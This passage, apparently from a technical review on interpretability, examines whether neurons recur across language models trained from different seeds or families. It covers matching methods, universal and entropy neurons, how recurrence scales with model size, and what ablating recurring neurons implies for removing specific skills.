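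These tests give good evidence that most matches between trained models reflect shared responses to text, but they don't identify which pairs match by chance. Requiring a minimum correlation would probably remove most of the matches that remain after shuffling, since unrelated activations have correlations close to zero over millions of tokens.

### How matching goes wrong

Models often contain several neurons that respond to almost the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons in one model that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. They compared the weights of such neurons and found very few exact duplicates. They suggest that near-duplicates may differ on rarer inputs, or that the model may combine several imperfect copies to reduce error.

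With k = 1, the mutual filter can match only one member of such a group to a given neuron, and which one it matches depends on small differences. Switching off only that member could leave its substitutes working, as with the hallucination neurons. *Rosetta Neurons* handles this by also matching a model with itself and grouping the units that are each other's close neighbors.

Several neurons in one model can also share a job that a single neuron does in another. Li and colleagues give the example of two networks, one representing faces with six units and the other with five. If the algorithm has to match every unit to a different partner, the sixth face unit is paired with an almost unrelated unit.

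Suppose a neuron in model A is active on a rare set of tokens, and n neurons in model B each cover an equal, separate part of that set. Its correlation with each of them is about 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.5 for four. With more than four, the correlations fall below 0.5, even though model B represents everything that the neuron in model A does.

Li and colleagues found signs of such division. In one network, 17% of units in the first convolutional layer and 92% in the fourth had no counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. They then predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that drove most weights to zero. In the first two layers, a few units were enough to predict each one, on average 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers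 could not explain why.

Polysemantic neurons have low correlations for a different reason. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* models two neurons that share one feature but mix it with unrelated material. Let s be the variance that the shared feature contributes to one neuron divided by the variance from everything else, and let s′ be the same ratio for the other neuron. The expected correlation is

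ρ = 1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

If the shared feature accounts for half the variance in both neurons, s and s′ are both 1 and the correlation is 0.5. If it accounts for three quarters, both ratios are 3 and the correlation is 0.75. Two neurons that both respond to French text, for example, can therefore have a low correlation if they otherwise respond to different things.

These calculations give a rough meaning to a cutoff of 0.5, but they don't show that it is better than other cutoffs. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal. Mutual matching similarly requires choosing k. A larger k gives more matches, though in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* it hardly changed how quickly the number of matches grew with model size. Comparisons made with one fixed cutoff are therefore more reliable than any absolute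 percentage.

The most serious problem for removal methods is that neurons with similar activations can have different effects. Correlation ignores a neuron's output weights. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in late layers that raise the probability of a group of tokens, such as years, and others that lower it. Those that lower the probability of years are active far more often when the next token is a year. An algorithm that compares only activations could therefore pair a neuron that promotes years with one that suppresses them.

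Ablation shows that matched neurons matter, but not whether they have the same effects. Bau and colleagues set neurons to zero in an English–Spanish model and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with human translations. Removing the 10% of neurons with the closest counterparts in other models lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the 10% with the weakest matches lowered it by 2 to 3. In Pythia-160M, switching off 2,672 Rosetta neurons also did much more damage than switching off as many other neurons from the same layers. To show that two matched neurons do the same job, researchers would have to ablate each in its own model and compare what changes.

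### Comparing whole layers instead of neurons

Because two layers can hold the same information without having matching neurons, several widely used measures of similarity ignore how a layer divides information among its neurons. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced. Let X and Y be tables of activations for the two layers, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. In the form given in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019),

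CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The entries of XᵀY are proportional to the covariances between neurons of the two layers. CKA adds up the squares of all of them, whereas matching looks for the best partner of each neuron.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that rotating either layer leaves the CKA score unchanged. If Y = XQ for a rotation Q, then XᵀY = XᵀXQ, and a rotation does not change the sum of squared entries, so CKA is exactly 1. In the earlier example of two neurons rotated by 45 degrees, CKA is therefore 1 even though no neuron has a counterpart with a correlation above 0.71. When CKA is high, individual neurons may match completely or differ considerably.

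Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, then measure how well the combined network performs. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) keeps the connecting layer simple so that it can translate between representations but not do much of the task itself. Its measure, the stitching penalty, is the combined network's error minus the error of the original network that supplied the later layers.

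However, a low penalty does not prove that the representations match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small image networks could perform well even when the early part came from a much deeper point than the layer it replaced. They suspect that the connecting layer had learned a different representation that happened to work.

Predicting one neuron from all the neurons of another model falls between matching single neurons and comparing whole layers. It can find information that the other model spreads over many neurons. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons of the same English–Spanish model by this method and also by single matches, scoring each neuron by its best match in the model where that match was weakest. Eight of the top ten neurons by single match mainly tracked a word's position in the sentence, while seven of the top ten by prediction mainly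 tracked which word it was. The models shared both kinds of information, but they seem to have concentrated position in fewer neurons than word identity.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, retain individual neurons but allow partial matches. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Each neuron in A sends out a total weight of 1/N_A, and each neuron in B receives 1/N_B. With P_ij as the weight sent from neuron i to neuron j, the similarity score is

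s(A, B) = max over P of Σ P_ij ρ(i, j), summed over all i and j

When the two layers are the same size, the best solution is a one-to-one matching, and the score is the average correlation of the matched pairs. When the sizes differ, the matching has to split the weight of some neurons between two or more neurons in the other layer.

Khosla and Williams illustrate the difference with networks X and Y, which have three unrelated neurons each, and network Z, which has copies of all six. If each neuron is matched to its best partner, X and Y both score 1 against Z but 0 against each other. Wide networks therefore tend to look similar to every other network. With soft matching, each neuron in X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6, so half the weight has to go to unrelated neurons and the score is 0.5.

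Both scores are correct, and the better one depends on the purpose. The score of 1 shows that every neuron in X has a counterpart in Z, which an engineer needs to know when transferring a located set of neurons from a small model to a larger one. The score of 0.5 shows that the two networks differ overall in their contents.

Soft matching can also test whether networks divide information among neurons in similar ways. Khosla and Williams gradually rotated a layer of one image network and measured its similarity to a layer of another. Similarity fell as the rotation increased, including for networks with different random starts, architectures or training data. CKA could not have detected this, because rotation does not change CKA scores. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching to whole networks by matching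 layers and neurons at the same time, which helps when the networks have different depths.

| Method | What a good score indicates | Result for individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Excess correlation | A neuron has a better counterpart than random mixtures of neurons provide | A score for each neuron |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Two neurons are each other's closest match | A list of pairs |
| Soft matching | Two layers have similar neurons in similar proportions | Weighted links between neurons |
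| CKA | Two layers arrange the same inputs in a similar way | None |
| Model stitching | One model can use the other's representation after a simple conversion | None |

A high CKA score or a low stitching penalty does not show which units a removal method should target in the new model. Matching units provides candidates, which engineers then have to test by ablation.

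## Which neurons recur when only the random seed changes

Gurnee and colleagues first measured how often neurons recur, using five copies each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium that differ only in their pretraining seed. They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through the copies and computed each neuron's excess correlation, averaged over the four other copies. They also ran some of the tests on Pythia-160M.

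| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons (excess above 0.5) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.3% |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

The paper reports 1.23% for GPT2-medium, but 1,253 of 98,304 is 1.27%. At this rate, 100 neurons picked at random from GPT2-medium would include about one universal neuron. Search procedures don't pick at random, so the neurons they locate for a real skill could include more.

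GPT2-small is the outlier, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small but less than a third of its share. These two models also differ in their training text and several training choices, but those differences can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT2-medium has the same text and choices as GPT2-small and still has a low share.

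A neuron's best correlation depends little on which copy it is compared with. The highest and lowest of the four values differ by 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for universal neurons. A neuron with a close counterpart in one copy therefore usually has one in the others too, so comparing just two copies would identify most of the same neurons.

### What universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token 1 or 0, for example according to whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label explains:

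score = 1 − [(1 − β) Var(a | y = 0) + β Var(a | y = 1)] / Var(a)

Here a is the neuron's activation, y is the label and β is the share of tokens labeled 1. If the neuron always has one activation on tokens with digits and another on all other tokens, both variances in the brackets are zero and the score is 1. If the neuron's activation doesn't depend on the label, the score is about 0.

The neurons fell into a few families. The table numbers layers from 0.

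| Family | When the neuron is active | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Single word (unigram) | The current token is a particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Letter (a kind of unigram neuron) | The token is a particular letter or, more weakly, begins with it | As above |
| Previous token | The token before the current one has some property, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
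| Position | The token is at certain places in the text, whatever the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | The token has a grammatical property, such as negation, a plural or a verb form | Throughout |
| Topic or context | The text concerns a subject or comes from a type of source, such as medical abstracts | Not given |

Unigram neurons are the most common. There are letter neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Among the topic neurons, one responds most strongly to places in Canada, another to places in Japan and a third to places in Latin America. Many others are active on any non-English text.

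Universal neurons also have a distinctive statistical profile. Before the nonlinearity, a neuron's value is z = w_j · x + b_j. In universal neurons, the constant b_j is usually strongly negative, so z is below zero on most tokens and the neuron is rarely active. On a few tokens, z is very large. The distribution of z therefore has high skew (a long tail on one side) and high kurtosis (more extreme values than a bell curve). Most other neurons have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as a bell curve does. A neuron that detects one specific thing should have the same profile as universal neurons, because most specific things are rare.

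Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalized large weights (weight decay), so they persist only if they improve predictions enough to offset the penalty. All these quantities can be measured in a single model, so they could help researchers guess, without training a second copy, which neurons recur.

### How many are skill-specific

Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether any universal neuron predicts the correct answers to a task, as a skill neuron does. Judging by the families these neurons fall into, few probably do. Neurons for single words, letters, positions and previous tokens respond to the form of the input, which almost any skill has to use. Syntax neurons are closer to being skill-specific, since a neuron for plurals could contribute to subject–verb agreement, but a model also needs plurals for many other tasks.

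Topic neurons are the best candidates for skill-specific units. However, a neuron that is active throughout medical text may only respond to the subject, and the model might answer medical questions just as well without it. Topics are harder to test for automatically than words or letters, so Gurnee and colleagues expect that their tests missed many topic neurons.

Reseeded models also agree most about general things in their predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of several Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' next-token probabilities P and Q:

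KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)), summed over all tokens s

The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. By the end of training, the copies agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more than before training, when every copy gave all tokens nearly equal probability. This result concerns outputs, not neurons, but it suggests that reseeded models have least in common in their specialized skills.

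### Roles found in the weights

The families above group neurons by what activates them. Gurnee and colleagues also studied what neurons do, using only their weights. At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If v_j is the vector of a neuron's output weights, W_U v_j approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit when it is active.

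A typical neuron has almost no effect on most tokens, and the tokens it does affect show its role. A prediction neuron strongly raises a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, and leaves the rest almost unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers a coherent set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron instead shifts most of the vocabulary, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these three types.

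The five GPT2-medium copies distribute these roles over their layers in nearly the same way. Prediction neurons become more common after about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, have largely the same pattern. Reseeded models can therefore have similar numbers of each neuron type at each depth, even though only about 1% of individual neurons have a close counterpart.

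Many neurons promote or suppress the same set of tokens, so switching off a single year neuron would probably leave the model able to predict years.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that effectively turn off particular attention heads by increasing their attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Heads often put nearly all their attention on this token. Attention weights sum to 1, so this leaves little for other tokens, and the vector the head copies from the first token is small. In the median head of GPT2-medium, its norm is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Deleting one such neuron's contribution from the input to a head in the next layer made the head attend less to the first token and increased the size of its output.

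### How an entropy neuron works

Neuron 945 in the last layer of one copy of GPT2-medium puzzled Gurnee and colleagues. Its weights were among the largest in the model, but it had almost no effect on the relative logits of different tokens. No later layer could use its output, so it was unclear why training had kept such large weights despite the penalty on them.

The explanation lies in the final layer norm, a step that rescales the residual stream x before the unembedding:

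LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

logits = W_U LN(x)

The mean and variance are over the coordinates of x, and ε is a tiny constant. The neuron adds a long vector in a direction that W_U maps to almost zero. The vector doesn't directly raise any token's logit relative to the others, but it increases Var(x), so the layer norm divides everything else in the stream by a larger number and the logits move closer together.

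For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. The neuron adds a vector that is about 1.7 times as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. This doubles the denominator and halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, which gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the tokens is the same, but the prediction is less confident. Entropy neurons are named for this effect, because the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits.

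Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by setting the neuron's activation to higher values. The layer norm's denominator and the average entropy rose sharply, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron in the previous layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and lowers the entropy. But in some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

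*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows where these neurons write. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the output of W_U. The paper calls these directions an effective null space, and the six entropy neurons it examines write almost exclusively into it.

To check that the neurons act through the layer norm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and recorded the average absolute change in the model's loss, or prediction error. This is the total effect, TE. They then repeated the ablation but kept the layer norm's denominator at its original value, which gave the direct effect, DE. The share of the effect that depends on rescaling is

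1 − DE/TE

For ordinary neurons the two effects were about equal, so the share explained by the mechanism was near zero. For the strongest entropy neurons it was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Entropy neurons therefore exist in five model families and in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the mechanism's share of their effect varies. Training choices may cause some of this variation. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training, had a more pronounced null space than a version trained without it.

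*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the explanation another way, by removing the layer norm. In the original GPT-2 medium, ablating the top three entropy neurons lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Removing the layer norm disabled these neurons, as the explanation predicts.

Entropy neurons seem to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. In one passage, GPT-2 small wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and an entropy neuron reduced the loss by spreading out the prediction. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents a large loss when it is wrong. It also raises the entropy when a text repeats itself and the next token is easy to guess. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. During the repeat, preventing this one neuron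 from rising above its earlier average lowered the entropy by up to 70%. Ablating three induction heads, which continue repeated text, sharply reduced the neuron's activation, so part of its signal comes from them. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether entropy neurons also regulate copying when the context conflicts with what a model learned in training.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. These neurons move the prediction toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Like entropy neurons, they adjust confidence in general and do not belong to any one skill.

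When a base model is trained further, its entropy neurons largely remain the same. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected the ten most likely entropy neurons in base models and in their further-trained versions, and found a high overlap. In an independently trained model, researchers can run the same kind of search, looking for last-layer neurons with large weights and little direct effect on the logits. They don't need to match neurons between the models or know their indices in the old one.

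### When universal neurons appear in training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured excess correlation across five GPT-2 small seeds at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the full run), using 5 million tokens.

| Training steps | Share with excess above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 (universal) | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
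| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At every cutoff, the share of universal neurons at the first checkpoint was already more than 80% of its final value. Most universal neurons therefore form in the first quarter of training, but exactly when is unknown because the study has no earlier checkpoints. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* also suggests early formation, since its counts of Rosetta neurons between Pythia seeds change little after the first 25,000 of 143,000 steps.

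The table also shows that lowering the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.4 makes universal neurons almost five times as common. Nandan and colleagues' figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT2-small, because Nandan's team judged each neuron against one other copy of the model at a time instead of averaging over four, and used a twentieth as much text.

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. In the last two layers more than 90% were, while neurons in layers 2 to 5 were less stable. Some of the neurons that dropped out may have changed very little, since a neuron loses the label if its excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49. A neuron may also keep the label but change what it responds to, because the measure doesn't compare its activations at the two checkpoints.

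### What happens when recurring neurons are switched off

Nandan and colleagues also set all universal neurons to zero and measured the loss and the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. Both rose substantially, although only about 5% of neurons are universal. Zeroing the universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than zeroing those in any later layer. This fits with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that single-word neurons are mostly in the first two layers, since every later layer depends on information about the current token.

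Nandan and colleagues' evidence that universal neurons matter more than others is weak. They report that ablating all non-universal neurons hardly changed the predictions. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small works almost normally without about 95% of its neurons. That is hard to believe, given inneratom-ai's finding that even the largest Gemma 3 model needs about a fifth of its neurons on each token, and that smaller models need a larger share. The paper also does not describe a control group with the same number of neurons as the universal group.

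*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports an ablation of 2,672 Rosetta neurons in Pythia-160M, about 7% of the model's neurons. The researchers set these neurons to zero and measured perplexity on text from the Pile. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. As a control, they repeated the test with five random sets of other neurons, each with as many neurons per layer as the Rosetta set. Perplexity rose much more when they ablated the Rosetta neurons than when they ablated the random sets.

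The number of neurons and the choice of layers can't explain this difference. Weight size might explain part of it, because universal neurons tend to have large weights and Rosetta neurons may too. But switching off these neurons does the same damage whatever the reason. The Rosetta neurons in this test had counterparts in GPT-2, a different model family, so the result applies to neurons that recur across model families, which is a larger change than a new seed.

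### Recurring neurons as targets for removal

A method for removing a skill needs neurons that matter a great deal for that skill and very little for anything else. The ablation results suggest that recurring neurons, as a group, matter too much for other things. Choosing neurons because they recur across seeds would tend to select ones that the model uses on all kinds of text.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* gives a reason to expect this. A model has more features to represent than neurons, so only the features that reduce its loss the most get a neuron largely to themselves. These neurons look similar in every copy of the model, while less important features share neurons in ways that differ between copies. A feature reduces the average loss most if it is common or useful in many contexts, and a narrow skill is often neither.

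Entropy neurons are the clearest case of neurons that recur across seeds. Researchers can find them in a new model from its weights alone, so they are some of the easiest neurons to locate again. But ablating them would change the model's confidence on every subject without removing any particular skill.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* describes an exception, a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript code and has a counterpart in OPT-6.7B. The researchers used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. It achieved an F1 score of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. A neuron without a counterpart, chosen from the same layer because it also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, and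 random selection scored 0.06.

This neuron would be a reasonable first target for removing a model's knowledge of JavaScript. But the experiment tested only whether the neuron detects JavaScript, and the model may not need it to write JavaScript. To find out, an engineer would have to switch the neuron off and compare the loss on JavaScript with the loss on other code and ordinary prose.

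## How recurrence changes as models grow

Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller share of universal neurons in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small, and wondered whether the share falls as models grow. They also cited Bills and colleagues (2023), who observed that larger models have fewer neurons with good natural-language explanations. They left the question open because answering it would have required larger models trained from several random seeds.

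*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* finds that larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of all neurons.

### A power law across model families

The researchers took models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and paired models of about the same size from different families. The smallest pairs have a little over 100 million parameters per model, and the largest pair is OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B. For each pair, they counted the neurons that are each other's best match on about 10 million tokens of text, then fitted a power law:

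R = c x^α

Here R is the number of matched pairs, x is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c is a constant that depends on the model families. A power law is a straight line with slope α on a graph with logarithmic axes. If α were 1, the share of recurring neurons would be the same at every size.

The fitted exponents are between about 0.5 and 0.7, and the fits are close (R² of about 0.99). The models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold increase. Over that range, the number of recurring neurons grows about 7 times with an exponent of 0.5 and about 15 times with an exponent of 0.7, so their share of all neurons falls to between 14% and 31% of its starting value.

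The same kind of curve fits a stricter count that includes only neurons with matches in two other families. It also fits image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, again with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7.

In DINOv3, a family of image models, the number of Rosetta neurons does not rise steadily with size, although its predecessor DINOv2 follows the usual pattern. DINOv3's developers added a training constraint that keeps intermediate representations close to their statistics from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how the neurons divide up features. The law may also fail for language models if developers change the training objective.

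### The same test within one family

The models in these pairs differ in training recipe and number of training tokens as well as in size. To isolate size, the researchers matched two seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. All of these models trained on the same mixture of text for 300 billion tokens.

| Pythia size | Neurons per model | Rosetta neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
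| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The fitted exponent is 0.68, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of Rosetta neurons by 2^0.68, or about 1.6. Their share of all neurons falls by about a fifth with each doubling and halves when the number of neurons grows about ninefold.

The exponent varies more from one model size to the next than the overall fit suggests. Between 31M and 70M, the number of Rosetta neurons nearly doubled, growing almost in proportion to the total number of neurons (an exponent of 0.98). Between 160M and 410M, the exponent was only 0.50. With five sizes and one pair of seeds at each, the data are good evidence that the share of Rosetta neurons falls as models grow, but weaker evidence for the exact rate.

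The falling share also takes time to develop. After 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens), the two 410M models had 9,770 Rosetta neurons, almost twice their final number, and the exponent across sizes was 1.11. It fell to 0.83 after 10,000 steps and 0.69 after 25,000, then barely changed for the rest of training. Differences in the amount of training therefore can't explain the final pattern among these models. Above 410M, the evidence comes only from pairs of models from different families, where training differs as well as size.

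### Why Pythia-160M scores 1.3% on one test and 8.6% on the other

Gurnee and colleagues found that about 460 of the neurons in Pythia-160M (1.26%) are universal. The mutual-match filter finds 3,156 Rosetta neurons in a model of the same size and family, almost seven times as many.

Most of the gap arises because the universality test requires a high correlation and the mutual filter does not. Even if every universal neuron were also a Rosetta neuron, at least 85% of the Rosetta neurons would fail the universality test.

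Chance matches explain little of the gap, since two untrained Pythia-160M models had only 97 matches. Near-duplicates would narrow the gap, because only the test for universality can count several of them.

Most Rosetta neurons therefore seem to partly resemble their counterparts. They may share a main feature but differ in what else they respond to. Switching off such a neuron in one model and its counterpart in another could remove the same skill from both models but cause different side effects.

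Gurnee and colleagues' question has a firm answer only for mutual matches, because nobody appears to have measured excess correlation over a wide range of model sizes. GPT2-medium has fewer universal neurons than GPT2-small (1,253 compared with about 1,530), though the number would have nearly doubled if it had grown with an exponent of 0.68. But if Pythia-160M is the smaller model in the comparison, the number rises almost exactly in proportion to size. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

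### A model of limited capacity

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* also offers a mathematical explanation, based on the idea that only the most valuable features have a neuron largely dedicated to them, and that these neurons are similar in every copy of the model.

Rank the features from most to least important, and let r be a feature's rank. The first assumption is that importance falls as a power of rank:

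w_r = C r^(−β), with β > 1

A feature's importance here is how much a clean representation of it would reduce the model's loss. The condition β > 1 keeps the total importance finite however many features there are.

Let s_r measure how well the network isolates feature r. It is the ratio from the formula for matched neurons (the variance from the feature divided by the variance from everything else), computed for the neuron most dedicated to the feature. It is 0 if no neuron isolates the feature at all.

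The benefit of isolation grows logarithmically. Suppose the feature's value has variance 1, and the rest of the network reads it from a noisy neuron. If the value and the noise both follow bell curves, the uncertainty left after the reading has variance 1/(1 + s_r). Raising s_r from 0 to 1 halves that variance, raising it from 1 to 3 halves it again, and the next halving requires an s_r of 7. Each halving reduces the prediction error by the same amount but costs twice as much isolation as the one before. The total benefit is therefore

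Σ w_r log(1 + s_r)

Isolation is also limited. If the average variance per neuron has a fixed upper bound and every reading contains some fixed minimum of noise, the total isolation can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons N:

Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The network's problem is to divide this budget among the features so that the total benefit is as large as possible.

At the best division, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any. Otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. The extra benefit for feature r is w_r/(1 + s_r), so this quantity must equal some constant λ:

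C r^(−β) / (1 + s_r) = λ

Let r_0 be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Setting s_r = 0 there gives λ = C r_0^(−β), and substituting this back gives the optimal allocation:

s_r = (r_0/r)^β − 1 for r < r_0, and 0 for less important features

The budget determines r_0. Treating rank as continuous and adding up the isolation gives

κN = ∫ [(r_0/r)^β − 1] dr from 1 to r_0 = (r_0^β − β r_0)/(β − 1) + 1

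For large networks the term r_0^β dominates, so r_0 grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

Finally, suppose a feature produces a recognizable match between two models when its isolation is at least τ in both. Solving s_r = τ for the rank gives the number of recurring neurons:

R = r_0 (1 + τ)^(−1/β), which grows as N^(1/β)

Since β is greater than 1, the exponent is less than 1, so the share of recurring neurons falls as models grow. A higher threshold τ reduces the number of recurring neurons by the same factor at every size but doesn't change the exponent.

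For example, let β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 3. The budget formula then simplifies to N = (r_0 − 1)². The results for two network sizes are below.

| | 10,000 neurons | 40,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rank with any isolation (r_0) | 101 | 201 |
| Recurring neurons | 50 | 100 |
| Share | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Isolation of feature 10 | 101 | 403 |
| Isolation of feature 80 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

With four times as many neurons, the network has twice as many recurring ones. Feature 80 is too mixed with others to produce a match in the smaller network but passes the threshold in the larger one. Feature 10 already had a recurring neuron, which becomes even more specific. (The shares are much smaller than in Pythia because the constants are arbitrary.)

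### What the explanation takes for granted

The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2, but nobody has measured β separately by ranking the features of real text by importance. Assuming that β is greater than 1 already guarantees a falling share, so the theory explains the shape of the law but does not predict its exponent.

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| There are more features than neurons at every size | Indirect, since nobody has a full count of a language model's features |
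| Importance falls as a power of rank | Taken from earlier theories of how loss falls with model size |
| Independently trained models rank features in about the same order | Plausible for similar training text, but not tested directly |
| Training divides capacity close to optimally | Not derived from how training works |
| Features are uncorrelated, and each model mixes the minor ones at random | Simplifications that make the mathematics tractable |

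The capacity model's first assumption is that a language model represents more features than it has neurons across all layers. This is a stronger condition than the one in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which proposed that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, and that this helps explain why loss falls as a power of model size. Pythia-410M has a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions but 98,304 neurons, so it could represent many times more features than it has dimensions and still have fewer features than neurons.

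The capacity model also partly conflicts with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main role, because it treats the neurons that don't recur as mostly mixtures. If Cammarata is right, many neurons have a clear role but no close counterpart, perhaps because each model divides the same material among its neurons differently. This could also make the share of neurons that recur fall as models grow, if larger models have more ways to divide the material.

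The researchers tested the mathematics with simulated networks of 1,024 to 131,072 neurons. They gave each neuron the isolation specified by the theory, added random interference, and ran the usual matching procedure on two such networks. The number of matches grew at the predicted rate for β from 1.5 to 3. This confirms that mutual matching can detect the predicted pattern, but the researchers built that pattern into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that trained models follow it.

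A comparison with Pythia-160M suggests that the theory is incomplete. If two models isolate a feature equally well, the theory gives their neurons a correlation of 1 − (r/r_0)^β. The share of partly isolated features with a correlation above c is then (1 − c)^(1/β). If a universal neuron needs a correlation of 0.8, which assumes a fairly high value of 0.3 for the rotated layer, then with an exponent of 0.68 about a third of the partly isolated features should qualify. Pythia-160M has only about 15% as many universal neurons as Rosetta neurons. The two counts come from different text samples and possibly different seeds, but the gap is large enough to suggest that real matches are weaker than the theory implies.

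### Recurring neurons become more selective

The capacity model also predicts that as a network grows, the average isolation of its recurring neurons will rise as N^((β−1)/β), while the average for the rest will fall toward zero. The researchers call this divergence the neuron polarization effect. At an exponent of 0.68, doubling the number of neurons would raise the average isolation of the recurring ones by about a quarter.

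Isolation cannot be measured directly in a real model because nobody has a complete list of its features, so the researchers used substitutes. For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with every token's unembedding vector and computed the excess kurtosis of the similarities. Excess kurtosis is near zero if the similarities follow a bell curve and high if the neuron strongly affects a small set of tokens. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for other neurons.

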